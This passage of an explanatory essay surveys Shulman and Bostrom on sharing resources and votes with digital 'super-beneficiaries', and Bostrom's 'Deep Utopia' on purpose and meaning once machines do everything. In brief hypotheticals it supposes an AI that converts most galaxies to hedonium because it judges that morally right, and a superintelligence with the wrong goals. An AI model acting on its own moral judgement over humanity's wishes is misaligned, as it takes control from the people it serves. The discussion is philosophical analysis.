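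Mathers replies that fair treatment needn't mean equal payments. Many governments pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, and few people call this discrimination, so a state could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good answer to the complaint about fairness, but the fund would still run out. At the earlier rate of 120 to 1, meeting everyone's needs would cost as much as supporting about 9,300 humans, and the fund can support only 1,000.

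The state would therefore have to favour humans or limit copying. Voting raises the same problem, because digital minds could soon outnumber humans and control the tax system. In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society with mass-produced minds must regulate their creation or modify one person, one vote.

Limits on copying digital minds would restrict their freedom to reproduce, which we normally grant to humans. Shulman and Bostrom test whether such limits are fair by imagining that humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Societies would surely regulate this, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child in advance. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Rules we would accept for ourselves in those circumstances needn't be unjust to digital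 minds.

Favouring humans just for being human is harder to justify. States spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners, but people have used similar reasoning to defend the oppression of other humans and the abuse of animals. Community ties might not justify it either, because we could be closer to an AI we work with every day than to a stranger on another continent. Some digital minds might also have unusually strong claims. For example, if a company deleted each mind after a short time to make room for a newer version, many would die young although they could have lived for centuries.

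### A very small share

Shulman and Bostrom's proposed compromise starts from three policies:

- (A) Humans get all the resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get all the resources.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

For someone who cares only about total well-being, C is about 99.99 per cent as good as B. They suggest that C may also be at least 90 per cent as good as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world so rich. They recommend making A and B less likely and C more likely, to hedge against moral error and avoid conflict.

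They don't explain the 90 per cent. Mathers assumes they mean that the richer people are, the less extra wealth helps them. A rough check, which is not in their paper, shows how much depends on the details. Suppose that the human population stays fixed and total wealth grows to 10^10 times today's. Each person becomes 10^10 times richer under A and 10^6 times richer under C. Let *x* be a person's wealth as a multiple of today's.

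- If well-being grows with log *x*, C provides 6/10 of the possible gain, or 60 per cent.
- If well-being is 1 − 1/*x*, which levels off as people get richer, C provides more than 99.99 per cent of the possible gain.

With the logarithm, C would reach 90 per cent only if wealth grew to 10^40 times today's. So the claim is plausible if human well-being has a ceiling, and much less so if it keeps rising. As Mathers notes, Bostrom suggested in 2003 that future humans might find very expensive ways to reach very high levels of well-being. Enlarging their minds, as in *Letter from Utopia*, could be one such way.

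Bostrom had proposed a more lopsided version of C in *Superintelligence*. There he imagines an AI that does whatever is morally right and discovers that this means filling the universe with hedonium. He would be inclined to set aside the Milky Way for humans and animals and let the AI convert the other hundred billion galaxies. The result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms" as converting everything, and he considers the choice consistent with giving morality great weight. A share of 0.01 per cent would be much more generous, at about ten million galaxies.

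In *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2014) objects to this use of fractions. He argues that only the difference in the Milky Way should count, because the other galaxies are the same under both options. Preserving the Milky Way might mean that 10^24 beings thrive where 10^45 could have been even happier. By utilitarian standards, that loss would dwarf every wrong anyone has committed on Earth. He compares the appeal to fractions to excusing a murder because more than seven billion people are still alive. Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference and doesn't know what he would do.

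His objection works when one person has complete control and knows that utilitarianism is true, but fractions matter when the outcome is uncertain. If a contest will end in either A or B, and A is worth almost nothing to utilitarians, they should accept a guaranteed C unless their chance of B is above 99.99 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as such a bargain, made in advance. It would be hard to keep once one side had become strong enough to break it.

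In *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman repeat the three policies and suggest minimums for what humans should get. The most modest is that everybody should have access to a fantastically good life. They find it less certain but still plausible that each person should get a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, or that present-day humanity should control a significant part of it, such as 10 per cent. They point out that people who care about total well-being don't mind where or when it occurs, so most of their share could be in distant galaxies in the far future.

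The philosopher Frank Hong argued in 2024 that giving humans a share could be part of the best outcome rather than a concession. He considers replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. This raises both total and average well-being, and if one such replacement is an improvement, each further one seems to be too, until no humans are left. Hong avoids this conclusion by counting each additional unit of a group's well-being for less. If the value of a group's well-being is its square root, and super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, the best division gives humans about 0.01 per cent of resources, the same share as in C.

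The match isn't independent support for C, because Hong chose the square root for simplicity. If he had used a logarithm instead, humans would get half. The result also depends on treating humans and super-beneficiaries as two groups, because humans would lose their extra protection if everyone were in one group. Hong answers that a morally relevant division should help explain large differences in well-being, as this one does. He also holds that worlds with different groups can't be compared, so his theory gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries.

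### Minds designed to agree

One way to protect a human share of resources would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would be wrong to build minds that reliably consent to human privileges. Many people would object to parents who genetically engineered a child to be obedient, even if the child grew up content.

They see two differences between engineering a child's preferences and designing a digital mind's. A child has a natural starting point that parents can leave alone, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered child might also suffer because the implanted preferences conflict with deeper wishes, whereas designers might be able to give a digital mind a mild concern for humans that fits with everything else it wants.

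These differences make the design less cruel, but the mind's agreement still isn't good evidence that the arrangement is fair, because the designers could have made it agree to almost any arrangement. Bostrom and Shulman are more guarded in *Propositions*. They still hold that giving AIs specific motivations is not generally wrong, but they warn that engineered consent doesn't reliably protect even AIs as capable as a human adult, and that a very compliant individual could copy itself into an "enormous exploited underclass". They add that we should try not to create minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

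### Is utilitarianism the danger?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this way of reasoning is dangerous. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that many AI developers lean towards utilitarianism, and that utilitarians who imagine a universe full of blissful AIs might risk human extinction to create it. He accuses Shulman and Bostrom of making utility monsters more palatable by renaming them.

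Their paper doesn't recommend replacing humanity, and C is meant to prevent it. But Hendrycks is right that B remains the ideal for a strict utilitarian, so the human share depends on doubt or bargaining. Commenters on the forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* offer better replies. One argues that utilitarians can have good reason to keep humans alive and in control, because AIs may be incapable of well-being or may turn out to suffer. Another points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals wouldn't aim at anyone's well-being, including other AIs'. A utilitarian who took this uncertainty seriously would therefore be reluctant to risk human extinction.

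Giving up utilitarianism might not remove the problem. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) review three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI systems. They find that all three endorse general principles that could lead us to put human interests far below those of other beings, and that all three play this down.

Hendrycks's own alternative, set out in *Eigenism* (2026), is that an agent should weight each individual's well-being by how closely that individual is connected to the agent's own pattern of information, then add up the results. A blissful digital mind with almost nothing in common with you would then have little claim on you, and so would many humans. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* asks in its subtitle whether you really matter 360 billion times more than foreign strangers. A commenter on the forum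 post notes that a table in Hendrycks's paper gives a family dog about 75 per cent of the weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

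## What would people live for if machines did everything better?

Under the compromise Shulman and Bostrom recommend, humans would keep only a tiny share of all resources but could still be extremely rich. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what such people would do with their lives. He supposes that humanity has developed superintelligence safely and used it well. Machines do everything practical better than people can, which puts people in a "post-instrumental" condition, and people can change human nature as easily as anything else.

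The book is part philosophy and part fiction. An older version of Bostrom gives a week of lectures, while three friends listen, object and work through handouts and fables. The writer Calum Chace complains that a dean stops the final lecture before it gets to the meaning of life. Bostrom says in an interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), that the book doesn't argue for a thesis. He wants to put readers in the right frame of mind, in case some of them one day have to decide what future to aim for. So not every line of the lectures is necessarily his settled opinion, though he repeats many of the main proposals in interviews.

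Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom Takes a Playful Dive Into Utopia* quotes a passage in which the lecturer compares deep utopia to a particle accelerator, whose extreme conditions reveal what our values are made of. Today a useful life usually also contains skill, company and self-respect. By imagining such a life without the usefulness, we can ask how much of its value would be lost.

### How far redundancy goes

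Almost a century ago, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people today would be several times richer and hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that we work perhaps 25 per cent less and have spent most of our gains on consumption. Our desire to consume more might never end, since two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world can't both have it, however much the economy grows. But wanting more money gives you a reason to work only if someone will pay you, and machines that do everything better and more cheaply would leave almost no demand for human labour.

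A few jobs might survive because customers want a human to do them. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom suggests priests, prostitutes and politicians.

Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem. People could build a culture around hobbies, conversation, nature and the arts. According to Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, Bostrom thinks this culture would emphasise enjoyment and appreciation instead of usefulness and efficiency. He also thinks people would first have to replace the present school curriculum.

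Deep redundancy affects hobbies too, because many have a practical purpose. People who run to keep fit wouldn't need to if tiny robots could condition their bodies overnight. Nor would you need to study a language if a machine could write it into your brain. Bostrom tells Bi that this would be extremely hard, because the machine would have to read your synapses, work out what they encode, find changes that add the language without damaging your memories or personality, and physically make those changes. He thinks only a mature superintelligence could do it.

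Even looking after children might lose its point. If an AI were better at it in every way, Bostrom writes, you might be "slightly harming your child whenever you indulged in some DIY parenting". But he tells Bi that replacing a parent would destroy something valuable, the continuing relationship between two particular people. He thinks this might be a loss even if the child never noticed the switch. So the argument that machines would do it better applies more to the tasks of parenting than to being someone's parent.

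The last step is a "plastic" world, in which people can reshape their surroundings, bodies and minds at will. Bostrom calls this power over oneself "autopotency". It could cure the misery of feeling useless, but it also removes another reason to act. A runner who no longer needs the exercise might still run for the glow afterwards, but in a plastic world they could have the glow without running. Bostrom compares practical necessity to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He worries that without it we might become contented "pleasure blobs".

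### The five-ringed defence

Bostrom answers this worry with what Cuthbertson calls "five rings of defence". A reader's notes on Goodreads' *Deep Utopia* page (2024) list them as hedonic valence, experience texture, autotelic activity, artificial purpose and sociocultural entanglement.

Hedonic valence is how good or bad an experience feels, and life in utopia could feel wonderful. Bostrom finds raw pleasure intellectually uninteresting but says "it might ultimately be the most important single thing". He suspects that people who look down on it would change their minds if they could try the pleasures that mature technology could offer. They might, but an overwhelming pleasure could distort their judgement as well as inform it.

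Experience texture gives the pleasure some content. People could enjoy contemplating beauty, understanding a truth or admiring goodness, which is close to some traditional ideas of heaven. With enhanced minds they might appreciate art that no human can follow today, though they would still only be contemplating.

People would still have autotelic activities, which are worth doing for their own sake. Someone who dances or sings for the love of it has no reason to have a machine do it instead.

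A dancer needn't be trying to accomplish anything, but some people want a goal they could fail to reach. Artificial purpose can give them one. Golfers make using a club part of their goal of getting a ball into 18 holes, so a machine that dropped the ball into each hole wouldn't achieve it. People in utopia could invent much larger projects in the same way, with rules that exclude technological shortcuts.

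Astral Codex Ten's review doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from your genes and training exactly how much you would ever lift, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. Competitors could agree not to look at the forecast, but they would also have to agree on which bodies to allow, since anyone could buy a better one. The review prefers Bostrom's suggestion, made almost in passing, of zones where utopia doesn't operate. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. Someone would have to decide whether to rescue a climber who had agreed in advance to refuse help but then begged for it, so politics might outlast most other work.

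Even a dangerous climb can seem pointless if nobody needs you to make it. The fifth ring, sociocultural entanglement, contains purposes that come from other people and from tradition. If you care about a friend's wishes, and your friend wants you to do something yourself, a robot can't do it for you. Bostrom admits that this bare example is "a bit hokey", but he thinks subtler versions are common, such as keeping up a tradition that robots could not continue on a community's behalf. His interviewer adds that a wedding speech written by an AI may disappoint the couple, however good it is.

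Astral Codex Ten calls some of this gimmicky, especially the case where a friend arranges to be sad unless you climb Everest. Another problem is that in a plastic world, your friend could delete the wish. Your purpose is secure only if your friend has a reason to keep wanting your effort in particular. Long friendships and traditions may provide one, but a wish that someone adopts just to keep you busy probably doesn't.

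Bostrom also expects people to notice what he calls quiet values. Urgent needs may hide weaker reasons for action, such as honouring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape, just as the sun hides the stars by day. A reader on Goodreads suspects that this just means lowering our standards. But you are right to ignore a sunset when driving an injured friend to hospital, and on a free evening the same sunset is a good reason to stop the car, even though it is no more beautiful. Small reasons would likewise deserve more attention in utopia, though this doesn't show whether enough of them could replace a large one.

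### Can a life be boring if nobody is bored?

People with autopotency could abolish boredom, perhaps by replacing the unpleasant feeling with a painless signal that tells them when to move on. But as Chace explains, Bostrom thinks a life can be boring even if the person living it is fascinated. His example is Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who rewires his brain to delight in carving chair legs and is still thrilled after carving hundreds of thousands of them.

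If you think Peer's life has something wrong with it, then interestingness must be partly a matter of what a life contains. The trouble is that a very long life might use up the interesting things. Whether it would depends on the standard, and the reader's notes on Goodreads lay out several:

- You learn something new to you. This can go on practically for ever, since you could count to numbers you have never reached or watch random events.
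- You learn something significant, such as a theory that unifies large parts of mathematics. The supply may be limited, especially of truths that a human mind can grasp.
- You are the first to discover it, and you were looking for it because someone needed the answer. In a solved world, there may be no such discoveries left.

Life in utopia would fail the last standard, but so would nearly every life so far, since most people never discover anything important. Yet we don't conclude that their lives were not worth living. The first standard is too easy to meet. A plausible one lies somewhere between, and Bostrom suggests several ways a long life could meet it.

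People could rely on goods that don't depend on novelty. Bostrom imagines someone on their 200th birthday drinking cup of tea number 162,330, which may be as good as one they drank a century earlier. Lives could also change at some levels while staying the same at others. Bostrom compares a life that can develop no further to a kaleidoscope, whose fixed rules keep producing new patterns. People could also ration their discoveries. Bostrom tells Bi that ignorance might become scarce, like bottles of a rare champagne, and people with very long lives might save some mysteries for later.

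Bostrom also considers changing what we find interesting, so that people who have exhausted the existing kinds of art learn to notice finer differences. This might be no different from learning to taste wine. But Peer could say the same about his chair legs. To tell the two cases apart, we need an account of which differences are worth noticing that doesn't depend only on what people have made themselves care about.

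It is also unclear at what scale variety matters. A planet could be full of different cultures and still be one of a billion identical planets, and a century might be full of surprises and still closely resemble the century before. The more we care about variety over very long periods, the sooner it runs out.

Bostrom points out that we already live with declining novelty. He tells his audience that no lecture is likely to interest them as much as the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. If novelty were all that mattered, life would get steadily worse from infancy. Adults have more sophisticated interests that make up for the lost novelty, and people in utopia might have even more sophisticated ones.

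### Meaning without making a difference

Golfers have a purpose on every hole, but few would call golf the meaning of their life. Bostrom draws on the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's account of meaning. Metz thinks meaning is objective, so changing your psychology until life felt meaningful wouldn't make it meaningful. According to Chace, Metz holds that a meaningful life improves overall as it goes on and includes originality and helping others.

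In *Deep Utopia*, a review with the same title as the book, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) argues that utopia seems unable to meet Metz's requirement that a person be oriented towards the good in a way that actually produces value. A surgeon who saves a patient produces something valuable, even if an equally good surgeon was available. But in utopia the machine is the better surgeon, so insisting on operating yourself would put the patient at unnecessary risk.

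Bostrom replies that we could be oriented towards the good by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around us. Utopia would contain more good things, and people would have more capacity to love them. He asks why that shouldn't be enough.

His own theory, "meaning as encompassing transcendental purpose", is designed to allow this. As a reader on Goodreads reports it, a purpose is the meaning of your life if and only if it meets three conditions:

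- The purpose is encompassing for you, so that it takes up much of your life.
- You have a strong reason to embrace it.
- That reason comes from something outside your mundane existence.

On this theory, a nun who spends her life in prayer has a meaningful life if there is a God who deserves her devotion, whether or not her prayers change anything. Her devotion fills her days, and such a God would give her a strong reason for it that comes from beyond her daily affairs. Golf would fail at least the first and third conditions for most people. The theory also allows different people to have different meanings, which fits Bostrom's joke that asking someone the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size.

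It is harder to say what an atheist in utopia would have a strong reason to embrace. The beauty of the universe or the goodness of other people might qualify, but neither gains anything from having one more admirer. The appeal to virtue also has a weakness, because love usually involves being ready to help, and in a solved world that readiness would hardly ever lead to action. Someone who agrees with Metz will probably think that this leaves out the most important part. According to Hammerton, Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows highly meaningful lives in utopia, but Bostrom doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals. This is still a good reply to anyone who thinks such lives are impossible.

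Astral Codex Ten also raises the question of whether religious purposes would survive if superintelligence settled which religion, if any, is true. The nun would lose her purpose if the answer were atheism, and even if it were her own faith, prayer might come to feel like paying taxes. The second worry seems weaker, since people don't usually love someone less once they are certain the person exists.

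### What can benefit a room heater?

One of the book's fables explores the good life by starting with a lifeless object, a room heater called ThermoRex. The world's richest man leaves his fortune to a foundation for the heater's benefit because he thinks it did more for him than the people around him did. The trustees have hundreds of billions to spend on an object that has no desires. They decide to give it artificial intelligence, and it gradually becomes conscious and superintelligent.

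Keeping the heater clean and in working order would benefit it only in the sense that oil benefits an engine. A hedonist would say that nothing could be good for the heater until it could feel, and a preference theorist would say that nothing could be good for it until it wanted something. The trustees solve this problem by creating wants and then satisfying them. But it isn't obvious that this does the heater a favour, because they may have used it as a component of somebody new.

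Near the end, a character asks what the trustees should have done if ThermoRex, soon after its first upgrade, had asked them to disconnect the AI and let it be a heater again. Agreeing would have destroyed the only being that had made the request, but refusing would have forced improvements on someone who didn't want them. A later, cleverer ThermoRex was glad of the improvements, but that would prove little, because the improvements produced the gladness.

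Unlike heaters, humans already have interests, so upgrades can benefit them. But people in a plastic world would face a similar choice. If someone turns down a change that would make them far happier and wiser, we have to decide how much weight to give their present wishes against those of the person they could become.

### Are the compensations large enough?

Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom never says how to weigh the goods against each other. Utopia might offer enormous pleasure and beauty while reducing purpose and meaning, and we can't judge from a list of gains and losses whether the exchange is good.

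Suppose we score lives out of 100 for purpose and out of 100 for everything else. A life today gets 50 for each, while a life in utopia gets 20 for purpose and 95 for everything else. On a weighted average, utopia is better unless purpose has more than 60 per cent of the weight. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why one Goodreads reader concludes that you would have to care a great deal about some very strict kinds of value to be worse off in utopia. That conclusion assumes that more of one good can make up for less of another. Someone who thinks that no amount of pleasure can redeem a life without real purpose will reject the average, and Bostrom gives them little reason to change their mind.

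In the Clearer Thinking interview, Bostrom says that ending the suffering of humans and animals might be reason enough to want a solved world, even before counting its positive attractions. He deliberately leaves this consideration out of most of the book. A fair comparison between a solved world and ours has to include the people whose lives are now mostly pain.

Astral Codex Ten proposes a different test, asking whether anyone could write a story set in deep utopia whose characters seem to us to have happy and meaningful lives. The reviewer isn't sure he could, and regrets that Bostrom doesn't attempt it in any of the book's stories. But stories usually need trouble, and a pleasant year with old friends can be very good to live through even if it would be dull to read about.

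### Whose utopia is it?

Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, objects that Bostrom considers only how humans would fare. She expects a plastic world to belong mostly to digital minds and other new kinds of beings, and thinks that any humans who lived to see it would want to change too. Bostrom answers that he set aside digital minds, along with the problems of controlling and governing AI, so he could ask what comes afterwards.

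That is a reasonable way to limit a book, but the two subjects are hard to separate. If the machines that run utopia are conscious, somebody is still doing all the work, and we have to ask how well their lives are going. They might be the ones with real purposes, and they might also be super-beneficiaries with a strong claim on the resources that keep humans in luxury.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related criticism in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, published on Overcoming Bias. He thinks the book serves people with values much like Bostrom's, and that the inhabitants of any such future would have very different values. Earlier societies would have asked about honour, conquest and having countless descendants. Some of those would fit into the fifth ring, which already includes ancestors and tradition, although conquest would require people who agreed to be conquered. Hanson's point is a good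 reason to doubt any detailed picture of utopia, but it matters less for the people who may soon have to choose a direction, since they can only start from the values they have.

Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) finds a stronger answer in Bostrom's brief mention that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. If wanting to be needed is a habit we would be better off without, utopia doesn't have to satisfy it. In a plastic world people could remove the desire overnight, but that sounds uncomfortably like Peer and his chair legs. Someone who lost it through years of reflection could more plausibly claim to have learned something.

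### Living through the change

Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks how closely meaning and values are tied to work, which has traditionally been a way for people to realise themselves. If work means paid employment, the connection can't be very close, because children, retired people and volunteers can all lead meaningful lives without it. If it means any serious effort to accomplish something, the claim is more plausible, but then Bostrom's third and fourth rings are an attempt to preserve work. Agatonović would have to show that people can't realise themselves through effort unless somebody needs the result.

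In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, the philosopher Lucas Scripter (2026) considers an earlier period, when AI has taken many people's jobs but society still revolves around having a job. A common reassurance is that people who lose their jobs can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in better activities than their old work. Scripter accepts that such activities exist but denies that they make up for the loss.

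He gives two reasons. Meaning is "embedded" in a society, so where people earn respect through their jobs, a hobby can't easily replace one. It is also "thick", in that it builds up over a person's life. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming a good carpenter can't transfer those years to painting. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link "deaths of despair" in the United States to the collapse of a way of life that depended on work and think the loss of money was not the main cause.

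Scripter allows that Bostrom may be right about a world in which nobody has worked for a long time. But his second reason could also apply to deep utopia, at least for the first people to live there. They would arrive with half-finished projects and skills they had learned in order to be useful. If superintelligence gave them the lifespans of over a thousand years that Bostrom considers elsewhere, they would have time to form new attachments. On Scripter's view, these later attachments might be just as valuable without cancelling the earlier loss. Bostrom suggests that we should ask about the best trajectory instead of the best state, and a slower change might let more people finish what they had started.
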